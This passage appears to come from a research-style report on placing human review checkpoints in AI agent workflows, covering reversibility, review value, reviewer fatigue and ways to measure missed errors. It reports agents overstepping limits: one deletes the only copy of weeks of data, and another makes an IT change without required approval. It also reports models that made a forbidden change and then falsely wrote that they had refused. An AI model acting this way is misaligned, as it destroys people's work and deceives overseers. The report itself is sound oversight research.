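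There may be no single right answer to which step caused a failure. About 43% of the failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' data had no single decisive mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps can each reasonably be called the cause, depending on what the agent should have done instead. Studies also define the failure step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which may come well after the original mistake.

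Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents' steps. In 25 of the human-labeled runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

An error label that is off by a few steps may not matter much to a reviewer who wants to repair the work. The inaccuracy matters more when someone uses the label to decide which agent to distrust or which part of the workflow to check next time.

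### What can someone still undo?

Whether a review comes in time to undo an error depends on what the agent has done by then. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, from three kinds that change something. The examples below come from *Task-State Governance* (2026), which uses similar categories.

| Kind of action | What can be done afterwards | Example |
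|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted |
| Compensable | Another action makes up for the effect without erasing it | Notifying someone by mistake, then sending a cancellation |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting an account's archive or settling a payment |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

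Renaming the chat account looks reversible by this standard because an administrator can change the name back, but that wouldn't undo the disclosure if a colleague had already sent the false Alex Turner something confidential. The misdirected message was compensable at best, because the agent could have sent a correction but the recipient would still have read the original.

An action can become harder to undo over time, because undoing it can also destroy work that other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's change also erased that person's edits. A merge kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve.

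Judging which actions are reversible is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI model, 75 ratings stayed the same and 67 moved to a category for actions that are harder to undo. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it, and both depend on where an organisation uses the tool.

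Restoring the agent's own memory is comparatively simple, because software can cut back its context. But Wang and colleagues judged this would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, even though almost none of the runs had changed anything outside the system. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to check. Still, a reviewer who rolls back a run should also correct whatever caused the failure.

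Starting again can add to the damage. Wang and colleagues cite *UndoBench*, a 2026 test in which agents sometimes lost the confirmation that an action had gone through. Retrying duplicated the action's outside effects in 53% of trials. With a payment, for example, this would charge the customer twice. Research on agents with persistent memory has mostly not addressed recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back.

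### What a search for dangerous commands misses

In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, 0.3% of tool calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands, or about one call for every five sessions. This is a poor estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions.

Checking a command against a text pattern doesn't show what the command will destroy. The pattern flags the deletion of a temporary folder that anyone could recreate, but misses a harmless-looking script that deletes files when the agent runs it. It also misses messages, payments and database changes unless someone has written the pattern to include them.

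In a safety audit of Rahman and colleagues' runs, a model identified 65 unsafe actions and judged 75% of them irreversible. A search for text patterns alone would have missed 77% of the 65. If the pattern used to count irreversible commands in the coding sessions missed them at the same rate, there would be nearly one per session instead of one in every five sessions. The two searches covered different actions, so this calculation only shows how much the figure depends on the pattern.

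Human annotators had marked the steps containing 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, because they were labeling progress on the task. Reviewers who check whether an agent is on course to finish therefore also need to check what it could destroy along the way.

### Review early, or just before the damage?

An early review can catch a false assumption before the agent builds on it. A review just before an irreversible action can prevent the worst damage, even if the earlier work is already wrong. A reviewer with limited time has to do less of one to do more of the other, and neither works for every error.

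In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of weeks of work from an experiment. The agent finished the project and passed the task's checks. Nobody reading its plan at the start could have predicted the deletion. A reviewer asked to approve the deletion could have prevented it, but only after checking whether another copy existed.

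In a travel plan from LongRCA Bench, an agent recorded nightly room prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected an error in the food and activity budget but not the lodging total. If the agent had then booked the room, a person approving the booking would have seen a plausible total. Someone who compared the prices with the listings when the agent first recorded them would have been much more likely to catch the error.

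Asking for approval before every action that might be hard to undo would also lead to too many prompts again. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary office and customer-service tasks. The rules would have stopped the agent at 1,904 of 8,761 tool calls (22%), nearly the same number as a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. At that rate, people could easily start approving actions without checking them.

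An easier solution is to make fewer actions irreversible. If the software copies a directory before the agent deletes it, a reviewer can check the deletion the next day and restore the files. If it holds outgoing messages for an hour, someone can cancel them during that time. Neither measure can recover information that has already reached an outsider.

Companies that use agents seem to combine short runs with barriers of this kind. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of 60 deployed or pilot systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Some agents could only read live systems and write reports for engineers to act on. Others worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, and their changes had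 to pass checks before going live. Agents that served customers often needed a person's approval at critical steps.

The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and agents have become more independent since then. "Intervention" may also mean only that a user read the answer and asked for something else. Even so, these companies had limited how far an error could spread by giving up long unsupervised runs. Reviewing shorter runs is much easier than reviewing a run of several hundred steps.

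Stopping often for review doesn't make errors easy to see. By step ten, more than half of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs already contained the decisive error, but in a typical run the first visible sign was still about six steps away. A reviewer at that point would have had to question an assumption in work that still looked fine.

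## Which steps deserve a human checkpoint?

If an agent stops for review every ten steps, the reviewer gives a harmless search the same attention as a deletion. To place checkpoints better, the reviewer needs a rough estimate of how much loss a check at each step would prevent.

### What is a review worth?

Suppose an agent is about to take a step that has a chance *p* of being wrong, and an uncorrected error would cost *L*. The expected loss is then *p* × *L*. Tests or a later review might avert some of that loss anyway, so a check now gets credit only for the share *s* that they would leave. The reviewer's detection rate is *d*, and the check costs *c* in time and delay. The value of reviewing the step is

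$$V = p \times L \times s \times d - c$$

An agent changing a company's customer database might draw up a plan, look up 40 facts about the existing data, run a migration that rewrites the live records, and submit a final code change. The figures below are invented, and the values leave out the cost of the review.

| Step | Chance of error | Loss | Share later checks would leave | Detection rate | Minutes | Value | Value per minute |
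|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10% | $2,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 10 | $96 | $9.60 |
| Each of 40 look-ups | 2% | $200 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Migration | 3% | $20,000 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 10 | $420 | $42.00 |
| Final change | 20% | $1,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 | $70 | $3.50 |

Reviewing the migration is worth six times as much as reviewing the final change and takes half as long, even though the final change is the step most likely to be wrong. Errors in the migration are rare, but they cause large losses that no later check would prevent.

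With 30 minutes, the reviewer should start with the steps where review saves the most per minute, spending ten minutes on the migration, ten on the plan and the last ten on the final change. If half a review of the final change saves half as much as a full one, the total saved is $420 + $96 + $35, or $551. A reviewer who followed the order of the work would spend ten minutes on the plan and 20 on look-ups, run out of time before the migration, and save about $101.

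Ranking by value per minute works best when the reviewer can stop partway through a check. If half a review of the final change is worthless, the reviewer should compare combinations of complete checks instead. Reviewing the migration and the plan ($516) is still worth more than reviewing the migration and the final change ($490).

The cost of review matters most for small steps. If the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, checking the migration is still worth $410, but checking a look-up loses 76 cents. False alarms add to the cost. A reviewer who stopped one in ten sound migrations, at $500 per delay, would reduce the value of that check by about $49.

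The formula also shows when something other than review would help more. If the software copied the database first, so that a bad migration cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the expected loss would fall by $540, which is more than the $420 that the review saves. Reviewing the migration would then be worth only $4.20 a minute, so the reviewer should start with the plan. Setting limits before the work begins, as the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did, can also reduce the expected loss without using the reviewer's time during the run.

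The values also depend on each other. If nobody reviews the final change, a mistake in the plan is more likely to survive, so the plan's share of 0.8 is too low. A team that drops one checkpoint should recalculate the values of the others.

### When more checking catches less

The calculations so far assume that the detection rate stays the same however much the person reviews. Suppose the reviewer has time for everything and checks all 40 look-ups before reaching the migration. Checking the look-ups is worth 40 × $0.24, or $9.60. If the reviewer is clicking through by then and the detection rate at the migration has dropped from 0.7 to 0.2, the loss is 0.03 × $20,000 × 0.5, or $300. Even a drop from 0.7 to 0.68 would cost $12, more than the gain from checking the look-ups.

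The fall to 0.2 is invented, but refusals of dangerous commands fell by about the same proportion in long sessions of Anthropic's permission-prompt test.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system sends every action above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

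| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer about two-thirds of the actions works better than sending all of them. Filtering by risk score means the reviewer never sees some dangerous actions, but is less tired when reviewing the rest. When Turan ignored fatigue and counted the worst kind of miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to send almost everything.

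This result comes from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to any real reviewers. If the simulated reviewer caught a constant share of dangerous actions, however small, sending more actions to review could never increase the number missed. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with people. The curve also overstates accuracy at the start, since real reviewers miss errors even when they are fresh, and understates it later, since the simulated reviewer never gets a break.

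The two-thirds figure isn't a target for other workflows either. It amounts to 80 or 90 reviews in a queue of 125, but in a queue of 1,000 actions, the same reviewer would be exhausted long before reaching two-thirds. Turan suggests that future systems should choose actions for review by the expected benefit of reviewing them with the attention the reviewer has left, rather than by a risk threshold alone. The database example is a manual version of this approach.

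### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a simpler version of the choice, in which a model either answers a question itself or passes it to someone else. Early work by C. K. Chow derived the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel studied "learning to defer", in which the system also takes into account how well the person would do. In its basic form, training minimises the expected number of errors

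$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,g \times \mathbf{1}\{\text{model wrong}\} + (1-g) \times \mathbf{1}\{\text{person wrong}\}\,\big]$$

where *g* is 1 if the model answers and 0 if the person does, and the bold **1** counts an error as one.

The system should therefore defer to a person when that person is more likely than the model to be right, which isn't always when the model's confidence is low. If the model is right 60% of the time on some kind of case and the person 50%, the system should leave those cases to the model. It should defer even when the model is right 90% of the time if the person is right 99% of the time and has time to review them.

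Most of these methods assume that the person's accuracy never changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead lets accuracy vary with the number of cases the person has already handled. In one of its fatigue curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, then declines towards 70%. The system learns to save the person for hard cases and to rely more on the model as the person tires. On four sets of images, it did better than methods that assume constant human accuracy. But the people were simulated here too, so the experiments show that a system can exploit a known pattern of fatigue, but they don't show what the pattern is for someone reviewing an agent.

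### How much review does a given reliability require?

A company might ask the question the other way round and start from how often the final result has to be right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed a test for this at the AI data company Scale AI. They ran 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

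$$R = c \times a + (1-c) \times a_h$$

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is how often those are right, and *a_h* is how often a reviewed case ends up right.

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. An agent passed if the data supported a reliability of at least 76% with 95% confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to pass, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

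Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Its confidence would be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, which left no workable threshold, so it could pass only by sending every case to a clinician.

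Testing on fresh cases made a large difference. GLM-5.2 seemed to need review for only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2% on the second half, but that was too close to the target to pass. Across a range of targets, only 46% of thresholds passed when they were set to meet the target exactly on the first half, compared with 95% when they were set to exceed it by five points. A company that sets its checkpoints from past work should leave a similar margin.

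The weak point is the clinician's review, because no one actually reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. They also calculated the lowest percentage at which each agent would still pass, about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. These aren't detection rates, because they also count cases where the agent was already right and the clinician left the answer alone. If half of the cases sent for review were already right, and clinicians corrected half of the others without spoiling any right answers, 75% would end up right. That would be enough for Sonnet 5, but well below the assumed 90%.

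The test also covers only review of finished answers, which let the researchers try many thresholds on the same saved runs. A check mid-task changes what the agent does next, so each arrangement of checkpoints would need its own runs or a simulation.

### Many small checks in a long workflow

In a workflow with many steps, a rule that lets most steps proceed without human review may still interrupt most tasks. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) studied this in *The Stochastic Gap* using a multinational company's purchasing records, which contain about 1.6 million events from 251,734 purchases. They modeled each purchase as a Markov process, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current situation. The situation includes the last event, the item type, the amount of money and whether a person or a system acted.

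Their rule sends a step to a person if the records contain fewer than 50 examples of the situation, a lot of money is usually involved, or the next step is too hard to predict. They measured unpredictability in bits of entropy, which is zero when the next step is certain and two bits when four next steps are equally likely.

With a limit of two bits, 72.2% of steps could run unattended, but only 49.6% of purchases could do so from start to finish. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, the figures fell to 53.3% and 7.1%. A few common situations, such as recording an invoice, explain most of the difference. In the later part of the records, 33 such situations made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of purchases passed through at least one of them. Checkpoints at a small share of steps can therefore interrupt most purchases.

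The expected cost of a case in their model is

$$C = c_A\,\mathbb{E}[\text{steps}] + (c_H - c_A)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{steps sent to a person}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{unreviewed errors}]$$

where *c_A* is the cost of an automatic step, *c_H* the cost of a step that a person handles, and λ the penalty for an error. The researchers then simulated a simple agent that always took the most common next step in the earlier 80% of purchases, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

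| Entropy limit | Human checks per purchase | Purchases completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

The strictest limit requires 1.12 more checks per purchase than the loosest and raises the share of purchases completed correctly by 10.4 percentage points. Each additional correct purchase requires about 11 more checks. At $5 a check, the strictest limit is worth choosing over the loosest only if an incorrect purchase costs more than about $54.

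A modern agent would presumably do better than one that copies the most common step. The simulation also counts a step as wrong whenever it differs from what the company did, even if both were acceptable, and it counts every step sent to a person as right. If people make mistakes too, the extra checks help less than the table suggests. Because λ is the same for every error, the formula gives a wrong delivery date the same weight as a payment to the wrong supplier.

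### Rules, scores or questions from the agent

A company could use fixed rules or a risk score to decide where an agent stops, or it could let the agent decide when to ask. Fixed rules are the easiest to understand and audit. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. Payments, deletions, passwords, permissions and outside messages each need a stated form of oversight, while routine navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards.

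A fixed rule treats every action of one type alike. Deleting a temporary folder triggers the same review request as deleting the only copy of an experiment, although reviewing the first is worth almost nothing. Rules that cover every action that might be irreversible also produce too many requests, as Waghmare and Sufi's did.

One possible solution is to let users write the rules, since they know what they care about. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another relied on a model to review the actions, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information,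 deleting things and reading private data.

The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for the model. The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

The rule-setters saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and approved more of the wrong actions, which counts against the idea that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, or perhaps people who had just set up rules felt protected and looked less closely. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show which explanation is right. The results suggest that removing routine prompts won't improve detection by itself, and that a rule saves attention only when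 it settles a decision in advance.

A risk score can take details into account, so it can distinguish between two deletions. It can also adapt to how much time the reviewer has left. But someone has to check that high scores match real errors, and the scores from Turan's model matched them poorly. To catch every dangerous action, the model had to send nearly all the safe ones for review too. The 125 test actions were unusually hard, so it might do better on ordinary work.

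Questions from the agent often take the least effort to review, because they point to a particular decision and the user may be able to answer in seconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that agents stop to check with users more often as tasks become more complex. It also describes two ways Amazon's Bedrock Agents can stop for the user, who can either confirm a proposed action or take back control to change its details. Taking back control seems more useful when the action is nearly right.

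But an agent can ask only about what it recognises as a choice. Sun and colleagues distinguish their work on important decisions that never reach the user from research on clarifying questions, such as *Ambig-SWE* and *Ask or Assume*. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a decision could greatly affect the result without seeming significant enough to interrupt the user. Across the 16 agents in the medical test, confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 56% to 71% of the time. An agent that asks when it feels unsure would therefore fail to ask about some of its mistakes.

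The methods work best together because they fail in different ways. A short list of fixed rules can cover the few actions that could do severe damage, a score can rank the remaining steps for review in whatever time is left, and the agent can ask about preferences at any point. No study has compared this combination with any of the methods alone.

At present, people mostly decide for themselves which steps to review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they reviewed changes step by step, and 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short reading the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee described almost giving up review under delivery pressure. A deadline leaves less time for review, which is a reason to stop checking the look-ups, but the migration still needs review because it is as dangerous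 as before.

### Approving the plan

Plans are appealing to review because they are short and come before any damage. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often than permission prompts. But objecting to a plan improves the result only if the person's alternative is better.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant that carried out everyday tasks such as booking flights. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or change each action as it happened, some could do both, and some could do neither.

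Editing helped with one flawed plan. The assistant had put two currency exchanges into a single step, so it carried out only one. None of the people who had to accept that plan got the right result, but 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But in the three tasks where the original plan was perfect, editing made the plan worse on average. For the simplest, setting an alarm, success fell from about 92% to 79%. Across all six tasks, average plan quality fell slightly.

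People were also poor at recognising flawed plans. Depending on the task, only 3% to 21% of those who couldn't edit the plan said they distrusted it. The plans looked plausible, and the errors were in details such as missing information for a later action.

Approving each action clearly helped in only one task, which involved picking an itinerary for Japan. The assistant often picked one that didn't fit the user's request, and the success rate rose from about 5% to 23% when people could intervene. Overall, 56% of tasks succeeded when people took part in both stages and 54% when they took part in neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

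The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025. Plans from current models contain fewer of these mistakes, so editing them would be less useful and more likely to make a good plan worse. But the participants were working on tasks that weren't their own. A developer who rejects a plan because it would change the wrong part of the program knows something the assistant doesn't. Plan review is probably most useful when users are asked about goals and assumptions, not the wording of the steps.

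### Checking halfway

A check in the middle of a task can save work as well as prevent damage. Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, has to redo everything from its first mistake, and makes no new mistakes when it does. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes an average of 4.1 steps. With another check after step five, it redoes 2.6. The extra check saves 1.5 steps, or 30 seconds at 20 seconds a step, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than 30 seconds. With an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the same check saves about a quarter of a step, or five seconds.

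*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of this calculation. It adds up the time a user needs to confirm that the work is right, find the first mistake if it isn't, and wait for the agent to redo the rest. A program then works backwards from the last step to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. The calculation allows accuracy to vary between steps, so checkpoints are closer together where the agent is less reliable.

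Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished in an average of 229 seconds with the calculated checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had fewer steps to think about. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred checking along the way.

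Mid-task checks saved more time when the mistake came earlier. They cut total time by about 29% for early mistakes and about 2% for those in the middle, but added about 4.5% for late ones. Mid-task checks would therefore help less with work such as software fixes, where the first mistake tends to come in the second half of the task.

The study measured speed and provides little evidence about missed errors. The calculation assumes that a user who checks will find any mistake, but people in the researchers' pilot study failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. In the main study, six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to look. The tasks also took about four minutes. In a task that runs for hours, a checkpoint interrupts the user's other work and takes a few seconds to review, but catching an early error saves far more time.

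### When nobody knows the odds

Few teams know their agent's error rate on migrations as precisely as 3%, but a rough estimate may often be enough to rank the steps for review. In the database example, the plan would rank first only if the chance of a bad migration were below 0.7%. The look-ups would need an error rate of about 29% to rank as high as the final change. Refining the estimates is of little use if the ranking stays the same across their plausible range.

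Where the order does depend on the estimate, a team can update the estimate as results come in. Zhou and colleagues suggest a standard method that treats the initial guess as past experience. If a team believes that 3% of migrations fail, about as firmly as if it had seen three failures in 100, it would lower its estimate to 2% after 50 more migrations without a failure. The lower estimate is only right if someone would have noticed a failure. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, three detected failures suggest that there were about four. If the team counted every step that nobody complained about as a success, its estimate would fall fastest for the steps people check least.

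A new version of the agent also makes the old record less useful. Chatrath and colleagues would rerun their test after any material change to the agent or its tools.

The formula is harder to apply to rare disasters. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $1,000, while a one-in-a-million chance has an expected cost of $10. Hardly any team has enough data to tell these probabilities apart, so the result would mostly reflect a guess. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. This is sensible as long as the list stays short, since each added checkpoint takes attention from the others.

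People may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. But the roles were designed to differ, so this is poor evidence of how much real reviewers would disagree.

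Three human annotators in Yan's study agreed much more closely, with scores of 0.88 and 0.89, when they labelled what 120 software tools do, what data they handle and whether they affect outsiders. It seems easier to agree that a tool sends a message than to agree on whether sending it is too risky. A team could therefore base its rules on consequences and debate separately how serious each one would be.

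Managers can disagree about the size of a loss and still review steps in the same order. If one puts the loss from a bad migration at $5,000 and another at $50,000, reviewing the migration is worth $10.50 a minute to the first and $105 to the second, but both would still review it before the plan.

### Decisions only a person may make

Some decisions need a person even when the agent is almost certain to be right. An agent may correctly predict which job applicant a manager would choose, but the manager still has to answer for the choice. The California law behind the Cigna case requires a qualified professional no matter how accurate the software is. The formula gives such checkpoints a value near zero because it counts only errors.

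Many of these decisions have no right answer. When the plan doesn't state whether accuracy or recall matters more, somebody with a stake in the result has to choose. The same is true of accepting a risk on behalf of customers or spending beyond an agreed limit. That person needs a short description of the options and their consequences, and the authority to refuse.

People can hand over some of these decisions if they do so deliberately. Turan argues that the person in charge should choose which kinds of decision to delegate, based on evidence of the system's reliability, and should be able to take them back. For example, after seeing a few months of results, a manager might let an agent approve refunds below $50 but continue to review larger ones personally.

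An approval can authorise a step without checking it for errors. A manager who authorises the migration in five seconds has accepted responsibility for it, but the detection rate of 0.7 depended on someone spending ten minutes examining it.

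## How can one measure what the review misses?

The 0.7 detection rate for the migration was invented, and a real team would have to measure its own. Approval records are little help because a missed error looks the same in them as a correct step. The team can instead sample steps that nobody reviewed, plant errors and see who catches them, or have two people review the same work separately.

### Sampling the steps nobody reviewed

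Choosing checkpoints by risk leaves most of an agent's steps unseen. A random sample of those steps gives some idea of what the choice left out. If a share *q* of them contain an error, and a reviewer who examines a faulty step notices the error with probability *s*, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* steps is

$$1-(1-qs)^n$$

If 1% of steps contain an error, a reviewer who catches every error must examine 299 steps to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors must examine 748, which takes 62 hours instead of 25 at five minutes a step.

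If the reviewer finds no errors in the sample, the error rate is probably low but not necessarily zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule to surgeons that after *n* operations without a given complication, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. For a reviewer who catches only a fraction *s* of errors, the limit becomes 3/(*ns*). If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 steps, the limit is 1% for a perfect reviewer and 2.5% for one who catches 40% of errors. At a rate of 2.5%, 10,000 unreviewed steps could still contain 250 errors.

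The rule assumes that the steps are independent, but agents' mistakes tend to cluster. Three hundred steps from three long traces therefore provide less evidence than one step from each of 300 traces. The team must also fix the sample size in advance. If it draws a new sample every time it finds an error, it will eventually get a sample with no errors, even if the error rate is high.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) removes that last restriction for the related problem of estimating how likely the next run is to fail in a way nobody has seen before. Its method gives an upper limit on that probability, which a developer can check after every run, stopping whenever it is low enough. On real coding sessions, the limit was tighter than one based on the classic Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance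 of something new from how many kinds of failure have appeared only once. A low limit doesn't mean that failures are rare, though, because the kinds already seen may still be common.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a single rare disaster. If one step in 10,000 would wipe a live database, a random sample of 300 steps has a 3% chance of including it. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors therefore has a 1.2% chance of noticing it, probably after the step has run. Even a perfect reviewer would have to review about 30,000 steps and find none like it to show that such steps are rarer than one in 10,000.

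Testing an agent on the same task again has a similar problem. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 customer-service and IT tasks and compared the database before and after each run. No task resulted in damage every time. In the development tests, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but a single run of such a combination caused no damage 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 made an IT change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

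Models in one family made the forbidden change and then wrote that they had refused. A reviewer who sampled only the transcripts could read hundreds of them without finding this error, so *s* depends on both what evidence the reviewer examines and how carefully.

A team can also combine random sampling with review by risk. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), an auditor checks every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. If that share is 5%, each error found there stands for about 20. The threshold rises when too many errors seem to be escaping. In the simplest version, the gap between the target share of unaudited errors and the actual share is at most

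$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{\text{expected number of errors}}$$

where γ is the random share and η controls how fast the threshold moves. With both at 0.05, the gap could be as large as 40 percentage points after 100 errors and shrinks to one point only after 4,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for an agent that seldom makes mistakes. It also assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If 10% of errors escape the audit and the auditor catches half of the others, 55% get through.

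### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Sampling requires an estimate of *s*, and the most direct way to get one is to plant errors. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was planted.

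*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener were enough to separate better from worse screeners at the usual minimum standard, where 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences. By the last six months, the number needed had risen to 189, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and their scores had bunched together. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, need a stricter standard, which required an average of 214 tests.

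The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the projected images also caught more of these, so the scores measured a real skill. But the screeners as a group found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images, so the projected images were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats got through.

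A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer of agent work catches 30 of 40, the estimated rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take nearly 290 planted errors. The airport put images in 2.9% of bags, and at that rate 40 planted errors require about 1,400 reviews. Most teams would have to pool results across reviewers and couldn't rank them individually. Anthropic's permission-prompt test planted one command for each of its 1,053 testers, which is enough to measure the group's detection rate but not any individual's.

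The planted errors also have to be realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of projected images and saw artefacts in 24% and an unrealistic scenario in 26%. When errors are planted in text or code, the mix of error types matters at least as much as realism, because it largely determines the reviewer's score. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 53% of the numerical errors inserted into astrophysics papers but 9% of the citation errors.

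The safest source of errors to plant is probably the agent's own past mistakes, but these include only the ones somebody found. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the share of the agent's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of separately planted errors the reviewer misses. The ratio could show how misleading the planted errors are. A reviewer who misses 60% of the agent's errors and 25% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2.4, so the planted errors are much too easy to catch. To calculate the ratio, the team needs some real errors found outside the review, such as through users' complaints.

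Reviewers can know that tests happen, as the airport's screeners did, as long as they can't recognise one. But planting errors makes errors more common, and people catch a larger share of things they see more often. The measured rate therefore applies to reviewers who expect tests, and it may fall if the team stops planting errors. Continuing to plant them also lets the team see when detection declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of projected images in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

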